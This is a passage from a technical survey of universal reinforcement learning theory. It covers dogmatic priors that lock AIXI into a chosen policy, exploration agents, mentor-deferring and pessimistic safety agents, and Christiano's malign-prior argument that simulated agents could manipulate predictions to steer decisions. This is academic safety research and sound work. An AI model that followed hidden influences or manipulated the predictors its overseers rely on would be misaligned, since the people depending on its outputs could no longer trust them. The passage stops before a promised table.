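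Leike and Hutter note that priors cannot do this in one important class of environments, ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the agent can always return to any state it has left, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent considers only such processes, and its effective horizon (the number of steps ahead that contain nearly all of the discounted reward) grows without limit, then a Bayes-optimal policy comes to do as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

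Both conditions are needed. The first excludes τ from the hypotheses, since τ offers no way back. The second ensures that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the horizon, because exploring a finite process from scratch to a given degree of confidence takes a fixed number of steps while the horizon grows. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with a bounded horizon, dogmatic priors return even in ergodic processes, because a punishment doesn't have to last forever to deter the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour of 100 steps without reward leaves at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of the total value, which is hardly better for the agent than hell.

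### Classes that do not contain their own mixture

In the original proof, the environment τ copies the mixture of all environments, so it can only be one of the hypotheses if the class contains something that behaves like its own mixture. AIXI's class of lower semicomputable environments does, but most smaller classes do not. For example, a mixture of two bandits is not itself a bandit with fixed arms, because its predictions for one arm change with the rewards observed from the others.

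*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by adding a modified copy of each environment ν. The copy behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The designer then moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. With ε = 0.01, an environment with weight 0.2 keeps 0.002, and its copy gains 0.198.

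While the agent follows π, an environment and its twin always give the same predictions, so Bayes' law leaves the odds between them at 1 to 99. The agent can learn which pair contains the truth and still be 99 per cent sure that departing from π is fatal. Following π again has the same value as under the ordinary mixture, and any departure has a value of at most ε. This bound is slightly higher than the first proof's ε/(1 + ε) (0.01 instead of 0.0099 in the bandit example), but the agent still follows π whenever the value of π is greater than ε.

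A statistician with a thousand candidate environments could therefore produce a dogmatic agent by adding a thousand twins, without universal machines or uncomputable mixtures. The thesis also describes the classes at risk more carefully, as mixtures over environments from which the agent cannot recover, where the earlier paper referred to reactive environments.

### How far the bad machines are from ordinary ones

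Since a universal machine can define a prior, we can compare the machines behind these priors with an ordinary machine U. As in the invariance theorem, the difference is the number of extra bits that one machine needs to imitate the other. The table lists upper bounds on this number from the 2015 paper, except for the Gödel prior, whose bound comes from the thesis. That prior targets a computable approximation of AIXI. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and m is the agent's lifetime.

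| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log2 ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

For the indifference prior, the distance grows with the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives for a million steps, the prior requires a machine on which every ordinary program is a million bits longer. A limit on the length of interpreters would exclude that machine.

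The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits on the bad machine, regardless of the policy or the agent's lifetime. Each additional bit halves ε, so with 20 bits the agent follows π until it expects less than about one millionth of the maximum reward. Programs for the bad machine also need extra bits to run on the ordinary one, and how many depends on how hard π is to describe. "Always pull A" takes a few bits, while a policy that follows a thousand-page rulebook takes many more.

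Those 7 bits raise the limit on mistakes in a deterministic sequence by 7 for a learner that only predicts, but they lower the bandit agent's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.2 at every step.

The Gödel prior needs no extra bits in one direction, because its machine produces the same outputs as U. Its target is AIXItl, an algorithm by Hutter that searches through formal proofs up to a certain length. AIXItl accepts a program only if one of these proofs shows that the program never overestimates the reward its policy will bring. At each step, it runs the accepted programs for a limited time and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest reward estimate.

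In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike modifies U so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If the search succeeded, U would output a promised value of 2, and no program would pass the test because the largest possible value is 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the modification never changes U's output. But a proof that some program passes the test would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this if it is true. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs and has no action to take. The flaw is specific to agents that rely on proofs, and Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated anyway, but it shows that two machines with identical outputs can lead to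 different behaviour.

### Whether it matters that the machines are contrived

Leike and Hutter concede that the machines behind both of their priors should be considered unnatural, and nobody would choose them except to make an agent fail. On the indifference machine, even the shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has time steps. The dogmatic machine is built to give one strange environment a very short program.

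The concession limits what the theorems establish about ordinary machines. On U, a program for τ must describe both U and π, which takes about K(U) + K(π) bits. If that comes to 200 bits, the program's weight is only 2^(−200), which will rarely affect a decision. To be dogmatic with ε = 0.01, a prior must give τ a hundred times as much weight as the entire ordinary mixture. Another environment gives reward 1 forever after the agent departs from π, and its program on U should be about as long as the program for τ. On an ordinary machine, the incentives to follow π and to depart from it therefore roughly balance. The theorems prove that bad universal priors exist, but they give no reason to think that a machine chosen for its simplicity would define one.

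A contrived example is enough, however, to refute the claim that Leike and Hutter target. Defenders of universal induction had an invariance theorem that holds for every pair of suitable machines. A similar theorem for AIXI's behaviour would have to cover the dogmatic machine too, so the existence of one such machine rules the theorem out. Defenders of AIXI therefore have to say which machines are acceptable, which was unnecessary for prediction, at least in the long run.

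One possible rule is to accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter answer that this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of reference machine. It is also hard to set the limit on interpreter length. Practical interpreters take many thousands of bits, and the sizes in the table show that a limit high enough to admit ordinary programming languages would also admit dogmatic machines for simple policies. A limit of 6 bits would exclude the machine with ε = 0.01, but also almost every other machine.

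An older result holds for any choice of machine, natural or contrived. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, on average over time, come to do as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His result covers agents with an infinite horizon and any fixed prior.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* starts the proof with an environment μ that has a safe action and an exploratory one. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The exploratory action leads through a series of states that give no reward, and the series is longer the later the agent tries it. At step t, the series is long enough that all the reward beyond it is at most 1/t of the total. Exploring at step 1,000 therefore leaves the agent with at most 0.001.

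Suppose the agent kept exploring forever. The true value of its policy at the times it explores would shrink towards zero, and since AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, the value it expects would shrink towards zero too. But μ is deterministic and predicts everything that happens, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent could always take the safe action, which is worth 1/2 in μ, so its expected value can never fall below w/2. This contradicts the assumption, so the agent must eventually stop exploring for good.

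A second environment could be identical to μ up to that point, but afterwards give a reward of 1 at every step once the agent takes the exploratory action. The agent keeps taking the safe action, sees nothing that distinguishes the two environments, and forever gets half the reward it could have had. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent has decided that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worth the reward it expects to lose. Genewein and colleagues describe the same behaviour more favourably, saying that AIXI explores only where it expects this to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

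The effect is milder than that of the dogmatic prior. The agent may explore extensively first, and it loses out only in environments that change after it stops exploring. A designer also cannot use the effect to make the agent follow a chosen policy. But choosing a better universal machine would not remove the effect. A different machine changes when the agent stops exploring, and for each stopping time, some computable environment begins to reward exploration just afterwards.

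## Which standards of a good agent survive a bad prior

An agent can be Bayes-optimal and still behave badly, because with a finite lifetime every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets several other standards, but Leike and Hutter showed that these either depend on the prior too or are met by every policy. The standard of acting optimally in the long run in every environment has neither problem, but meeting it requires so much exploration that the agent may destroy itself.

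### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they took the value of a policy in every environment and averaged these values using the weights of a universal prior:

Υ(π) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) · (the value of π in ν from the start)

This score equals the value of π in the mixture ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test and the agent use the same prior. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment in the class always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does. A variant of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

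AIXI can score near the minimum on a test that uses a different prior from its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, a program can come within 0.01 of the minimum by storing what the lowest-scoring policy would do in the first 44 steps. Under a dogmatic prior for this computable policy, AIXI imitates it and scores almost as badly, although AIXI still updates by Bayes' law and plans perfectly.

One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the test. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever. A prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.001 is still universal. Under this prior, AIXI scores less than 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999. That includes the policy of always doing nothing,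 provided AIXI's first action is to do something. Leike and Hutter also prove a general version, in which the score of any computable policy, including "do nothing", can be brought arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing a suitable universal prior.

No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999 on the heaven-or-hell test. A policy that picks the right first action and then acts as badly as it can in all other environments beats one that picks the wrong first action and then acts perfectly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that random policies can score between these values. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two kinds of first action scores about 0.5.

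These tests are as contrived as the dogmatic machine, and the scores on an ordinary machine may be sensible. But the measure cannot help anyone choose a prior, because calculating a score already requires one. The choice of prior also determines which agent is at the far end of Genewein and colleagues' scale of machine intelligence.

Some recent guarantees are also relative to an agent's beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They prove that these agents eventually respond almost optimally to their own beliefs about the universe and the other agents in it, provided their hypotheses include the true universe. The result is about how the behavior of several learners converges. It does not rule out bad priors, since a dogmatic agent also responds optimally to its beliefs.

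### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The definition does not weight environments, so it does not depend on a prior. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses, but every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

To prove this, suppose that another policy π′ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both could have produced, at a time when rewards still count. If this history is nine steps long, we can build an environment μ that produces the same nine observations and rewards whatever the agent does. From step 10 on, μ gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's tenth action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise.

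Both policies collect the same rewards for nine steps. From then on, π gets 1 at every step and π′ gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps from the tenth onwards carry 0.9^9 ≈ 0.39 of the total weight, so π beats π′ by that amount in μ. This contradicts the assumption that π′ does at least as well as π in every environment.

The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes than AIXI's. Leike and Hutter proved the result for deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to stochastic ones. For any policy and any departure from it, AIXI's class contains an environment where the departure earns less reward. Pareto optimality therefore excludes no policy, not even one that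 always passes up the better lever.

### Optimality in the long run

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. On this view, the problem is how the agent chooses actions, and designers can fix it by making the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward.

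Low regret is a natural aim for this extra exploration, but no agent can achieve it in every environment. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight, and a good learner's regret should grow more slowly than the number of steps. Suppose one door leads to heaven and another to hell, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that picks the left door loses everything in one of the two possible environments, and an agent that tosses a coin expects to lose half in each.

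Asymptotic optimality is more forgiving because it only compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. Write V*(h) for the highest value that any policy could have in the true environment after the history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy there. The shortfall V*(h) − V(h) has to go to zero in every environment in the class, on the histories that the agent itself produces. There are three main versions:

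| Version | What has to go to zero | Who achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the shortfall, with probability 1 | Inq, if its horizon is bounded |
| In mean | the expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | the average shortfall over all steps so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp, under a condition on its horizon |

Suppose the better of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the worse one with probability 1/3. An agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps. It satisfies the weak version in this environment because the trials of the worse lever take up a vanishing share of its time. It fails the strong version because its shortfall just before each trial never shrinks. With a discount factor of 0.9, that shortfall is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033.

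In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter's 2015 list of standards therefore describes the strong version as impossible, but agents that sometimes act at random can avoid this result. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring at each step falls toward zero, but it never stops exploring for good. On average, it would explore about 14 times in the first million steps and about 7 more times before step one billion.

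An asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for as long as its effective horizon rather than for a single step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment in which a high reward lies at the end of a long path that opens at some unknown time. The agent has to walk the whole path to find out whether it is open, and if it is closed, the agent has to come back later. AIXI does not keep exploring this way, because it eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough.

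### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only information. The agent measures its uncertainty about the environment by the entropy of its beliefs, in bits. The expected information gain of a policy is how much the agent expects this entropy to fall if it follows the policy.

BayesExp calculates the largest information gain it could expect over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. If not, it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would, and recalculates. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

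The dogmatic bandit from the previous section shows why this overcomes a bad prior. Arm A pays 0.2, arm B would pay 0.9, and the agent assigns probability 100/101 to the hypothesis that pulling B leads to hell. Suppose, for simplicity, that it assigns the remaining 1/101 to B paying 0.9. A single pull of B would reveal which hypothesis is true, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's belief, about 0.08 bits. This doesn't change while the agent avoids B, because its beliefs about B stay the same. If the threshold at step t is 1/√t, it drops below 0.08 after about 156 steps, and BayesExp pulls B.

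A more extreme prior only delays the pull. If the prior odds are a million to one, the pull has an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits, and BayesExp makes it after roughly two billion steps.

A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration becomes rarer. Suppose the prior's entropy is 20 bits, the discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold for exploring is 1/√t. The agent then expects to start at most 20√t exploratory phases in the first t steps. After 100 million steps, this allows up to 200,000 phases of about 88 steps each, or 18 per cent of the agent's time. After 10 billion steps, the limit is about 2 per cent. Lattimore's theorem requires the effective horizon divided by the threshold to grow more slowly than t, so that this share tends to zero. BayesExp is then weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment in its class.

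### Thompson sampling and Inq

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) presents a version in which the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. It then draws again, using beliefs that it has updated by Bayes' law in the meantime.

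On the dogmatic bandit, each draw has a 1 in 101 chance of selecting an environment in which B gives a reward of 0.9. With a horizon of 44 steps, the agent needs on average about 101 draws, or 4,400 steps, before it first pulls B. It then sees that B is safe and rejects the dogma. Keeping to one environment for a whole horizon matters when the reward lies at the end of a long path, because an agent that drew a new one at each step would usually turn back before reaching it.

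This works in general because the probability of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and acting on it. The agent also sometimes draws a false environment in which a different policy would do better, and acting on it reveals the error. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, provided the prior gives each of them some weight. They add that if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the discount function meets some minor conditions, its regret grows more slowly than time.

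*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first agent shown to meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At each step it may take the next action of an expedition, with a probability that rises with the expected information gain up to a cap. For an expedition of m steps, the cap is 1/(m²(m + 1)) per step, which keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1.

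Inq decides afresh at every step, so it may abandon an expedition before finishing it. The probability of choosing a ten-step expedition is capped at 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is below 1 in 10^30, though other choices may happen to produce the same actions. For exploration, the theorem requires only that such expeditions remain possible forever. It also requires a bounded horizon and a prior with finite entropy, for which Cohen and colleagues use weights that fall slightly faster than 2^(−K).

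All three agents update their beliefs by Bayes' law but don't always act Bayes-optimally. On the dogmatic bandit, each agent expects a value of 0.0089 from pulling B and 0.2 from staying with A, yet eventually pulls B. Acting this way gives the agents a guarantee that holds for dogmatic priors as well as sensible ones. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

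### Why trying everything is dangerous

Exploration helped because the dogma about arm B was false. Suppose instead that it is true, and pulling B leads to zero reward forever. The dogmatic AIXI stays with A and gets 0.2 at every step, the most any agent could get. An asymptotically optimal agent with the same prior eventually pulls B and gets nothing from then on. It still meets the standard, because after the pull its value equals the best possible value, which is now 0.

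*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* turns this example into a theorem. It assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then try everything. For any computable policy, any number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

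The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries some course of action only five times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth try, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it would behave the same way in either. In the second, it would never make the sixth try and would always miss the reward, so its shortfall would never go to zero. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal, which requires it to do well in every computable environment.

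The dogmatic prior used an environment that agreed with all the evidence and punished any deviation to keep the agent from exploring. This argument uses an environment that also agrees with all the evidence but rewards deviation, which forces the agent to explore.

Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 per cent each time, and the opportunity keeps coming up. The agent will keep taking it. After 459 attempts its chance of survival is below 1 per cent, and in the long run it is zero, unless the opportunities stop. For an agent in the real world, this would mean a severe loss of abilities, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. The paper's term for such an agent is "incapacitated". A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the opportunities take up a lasting share of their time. BayesExp, Thompson sampling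 and Inq try everything even if heaven exists.

An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle questions that a person can leave open. One researcher, for example, wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make him fly. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out.

This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more reasonable. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes at least 99 per cent sure that the action will never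 give 1. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal agent stops. Stopping may lose the agent half its possible reward forever, but it would save the agent if the untested action were fatal.

Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. Under that assumption, Thompson sampling also has a good regret guarantee. But the assumption excludes the environments in which careless exploration does the most harm, so results that rely on it are weak evidence about agents that can do permanent damage.

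### Leaving exploration to a mentor

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* also proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a program. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. It estimates how much it would learn about both by handing control to the mentor for various numbers of steps, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

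Two theorems show that, in the limit, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero and Mentee's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. The theorems require a bounded horizon, priors with finite entropy, and a positive prior probability for the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor does not need to be an expert.

The proof again relies on a finite-entropy prior leaving only finitely many bits to learn. If Mentee kept deferring to the mentor with more than some fixed probability, it would have to expect a fixed amount of information each time, which over an unlimited lifetime would add up to more than there is to learn. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts the reward of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would switch if the mentor's were better.

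How well this protects against a bad prior depends on the mentor, because Mentee's reward must eventually match the mentor's but isn't guaranteed to exceed it. On the dogmatic bandit, a mentor who pulls B shows Mentee that B gives a reward of 0.9, while one who always pulls A gives Mentee no evidence against the dogma.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. All the agents planned approximately,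 looking six steps ahead.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions may not be. It can generalise wrongly from what it has seen and enter a trap while trying to maximise reward. The theorem about matching the mentor would still hold afterwards, because it compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, and a mentor in the same trap would do no better.

### Pessimism over several hypotheses

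*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds protection for the steps that the agent takes by itself. The agent selects hypotheses in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold action is worth 0.8 under the most probable hypothesis and 0 under the second, and a cautious action is worth 0.5 under both. Maximising expected reward favours the bold action, whose expected reward is at least 0.72. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the two most probable hypotheses, finds that the bold action could be worth 0, and chooses the cautious one. With β = 0.85, it considers only the most probable hypothesis and chooses the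 bold action.

Since pessimism discourages exploration, this agent has a mentor too. At each step it draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that environment. The agent asks the mentor to act if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor to act goes to zero.

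The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event and μ the true environment. Define a twin of μ that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, the evidence leaves the odds between μ and its twin unchanged. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the hypotheses that the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers some other action, or asks the mentor if every action looks that bad. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by itself is at least

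1 − (1 − β) / (the twin's prior weight)

If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Designers can lower this requirement by letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which raises the probabilities of the true environment and its twin. A program must be able to recognise E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's hypotheses, but the designers do not need to describe E or even think of it. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and always gives some positive reward. The calculations are intractable for realistic classes of hypotheses.

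The agent can do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. For every β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Neither action is new, so this improvement is consistent with the safety theorem. But the theorem applies to good new events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also refrain from causing a good event that nobody has caused before.

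This proof uses the same kind of twin as the dogmatic prior. A dogmatic prior even makes the safety guarantee easier to obtain, because it gives such twins a large weight. On the bandit, a pessimistic agent would avoid arm B at least as firmly as AIXI does, but its mentor can pull B. One safe pull refutes the twin, and after that the agent can pull B without breaking a precedent. The prior still affects how high β has to be and how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

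## The case that simulators dominate the Solomonoff prior

The dogmatic prior had to be built deliberately, because on an ordinary universal machine the environment that punishes every departure from a policy gets too little weight to matter. In 2016 Christiano argued that ordinary machines have a different problem, which is that some short programs describe universes where intelligent beings evolve, and some of these beings may try to influence anyone who relies on the Solomonoff prior. Christiano calls them consequentialists, meaning agents with preferences about what happens. A plainer name is simulators, since they would work by simulating other universes.

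A prior is malign if agents inside its hypotheses substantially control its predictions and pursue their own ends. Christiano thinks simulators probably hold the largest share of the Solomonoff prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses it for a decision that matters. Unlike Leike and Hutter's results, which are theorems, his argument is informal, and whether it succeeds depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

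### A camera and the programs that predict it

Suppose someone records a long sequence of bits from a camera, uses the Solomonoff prior to predict how the sequence will continue, and bases important decisions on the prediction. The direct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe from the beginning and prints what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also needs an output rule that specifies which features of the simulated universe to print.

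Nothing in fundamental physics marks out a camera, so the output rule has to specify Earth among all the planets, then one device on Earth, and then how that device turns light into bits as it moves through space. For comparison, identifying one cubic metre of the observable universe by number would take about 268 bits. Christiano concludes that the direct program is long enough for a quite different program to be shorter.

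Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates this with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. So for nearly every task, the shortest program in the new language is exec, with each letter typed ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would benefit from them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the camera might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to predict the camera.

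### Agents in a short program

A program can produce intelligent beings without describing them. It needs only simple laws, a starting state and enough running time, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize long running times. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can produce universes rich enough for life. Once intelligent life appears, it tends to spread and eventually control much of its universe.

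Some civilisations would eventually understand their physics completely and notice that it fits into a very short program. In a later retelling, Christiano imagines a civilisation that finds its universe is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has already studied a vast range of possible civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines its universal prior with Turing machines. Its physics looks like a hypothesis that such a prior would weight heavily. The civilisation can infer that its behaviour affects what that prior predicts, and so can affect the decisions of whoever uses it.

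Simulators could gain a lot by controlling the prior's predictions. Xu gives the example of people who use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Simulators who controlled that prediction could get these people to run a program that creates the simulators in a universe they could not otherwise reach.

Only a few civilisations need to try. If a civilisation adopts this plan with probability 1/1,000, its weight falls by as much as if its program were about 10 bits longer. A civilisation can also save resources by drawing lots, so that it acts on the plan with probability 1 per cent and otherwise uses nothing. This lowers its weight by the equivalent of about 7 bits. Christiano points out that a group with a large lead can easily absorb this loss. If the simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the direct hypothesis, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. Halving their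 chance of acting reduces this only to 99.8 per cent.

### Guessing the output rule

We can see how agents might affect a prediction by imagining ourselves as the simulators. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100 onwards, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could make this program print whatever they liked by moving iron, but nobody would have much reason to, because the program is so complicated that it has almost no weight in the prior. Simulators would instead look for the output rules with the most weight.

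The simulators can't observe which output rule a program uses to extract bits from their universe, but they can list the possible rules and favour the simplest. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule, a universe might start from a single live cell. One of the simplest output rules would read the cell at that location at regular intervals. The simulators could take control of that location and write a message there. They could also write in many places at once by controlling the most energetic events in their universe, arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building enormous numbers of cameras. If two output rules require conflicting messages, the simulators can choose between them at random, with probabilities proportional to the rules' weights.

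Christiano thinks this gives simulators a large advantage over the camera on Earth, whose makers did not care how easily a program could read its data. If our universe were a cellular automaton, the camera's data would be spread over a vast pattern of cells on a moving hard drive. Simulators could put the same data into one cell at successive time steps, so a much shorter rule would find it.

Intelligent life appears late in a universe's history, so an output rule that simulators can use must also start reading late. Specifying a late start need not take many bits, since some very large numbers have short descriptions. The rule could instead start reading when a particular pattern appears, if the simulators are able to produce that pattern. The direct program also has to specify when the camera starts recording. Critics reply that simulators could never learn how an output rule turns what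 it reads into bits, and so could not control the output.

### Aiming at important decisions

To decide what to output, the simulators would, according to Christiano, search the universes they care about for places where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes this step in full but objects that nobody in a computable universe can simulate the exact use of an uncomputable prior. The best targets are places where the user's version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the simulators' own universe and output rule, because the simulators have the most influence there.

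The simulators pick a target at random, weighted by its importance and by this influence. They simulate the people there, work out what data those people will feed to the prior, and write the same data where they expect an output rule to read it.

Simulators save bits by aiming only at places where someone uses the prior for something important, a saving known as the anthropic update. An output rule that doesn't take decisions into account has to single out a particular camera from all the other places in a universe, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. In Christiano's illustration, one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, so ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. Simulators are much more likely to choose a camera that guides a robot's decisions than other objects on Earth, even though the camera is no easier to describe.

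Xu divides the saving differently. Perhaps one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a universal machine that favours the simulators' universe, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest the simulators, that saves another 10 bits. Xu presents these figures as guesses.

No predictor, including a simulator, can do better than the Solomonoff prior on every possible sequence. Simulators gain accuracy on the sequences they care about by giving up accuracy on all the others. For example, they can ignore universes without life when making predictions.

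### Why their share should grow with data

Christiano argues that evidence should on average favour the simulators. Let q be the probability distribution over the sequences that people feed to the prior when they make important decisions, with each decision weighted by its importance. Suppose the simulators manage to write sequences drawn from q. Let r be the weighted average of the predictions of all other programs. After the data x, Bayes' law gives

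new odds for the simulators = old odds · q(x) / r(x)

The logarithm of q(x) / r(x), averaged over sequences drawn from q, is at least zero for any r, and is exactly zero only if r equals q. So the data should on average raise the odds, measured in bits.

For example, suppose there are two equally important decisions, one based on sequence A and the other on sequence B. The simulators give each sequence a probability of 1/2, while a rival gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1. The simulators lose 0.85 bits to the rival where the data turn out to be A and gain 2.32 bits where the data turn out to be B, for an average gain of about 0.74 bits.

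The argument is about the average over all important decisions and doesn't guarantee that simulators dominate in any single decision. For a particular camera, the direct program predicts better than q because it doesn't spread its probability over other targets. But it starts with a low weight because it needs a long output rule to find that camera. Once the simulators have picked the same camera and are predicting it correctly, further data don't change the odds between the two hypotheses, as with the hundred black ravens.

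Christiano thinks the simulators plausibly start with more than one part in a million or one part in a billion of the prior, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting. One in a billion is about 30 bits, so simulators starting there would match the combined weight of all their rivals after gaining about 30 bits on them.

A serious rival would therefore have to be about as short as the simulators' program and concentrate on important uses of the prior. One candidate is a program that directly searches for such uses, without evolved agents. Christiano doubts that it would be short enough, because it would have to contain a description of the universal prior. Even a simple interpreter for a programming language takes many more bits than the simplest universes one can write in that language.

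### A count in bits

The table illustrates the comparison with invented numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. The simulators in this example live in a universe with the same laws as ours.

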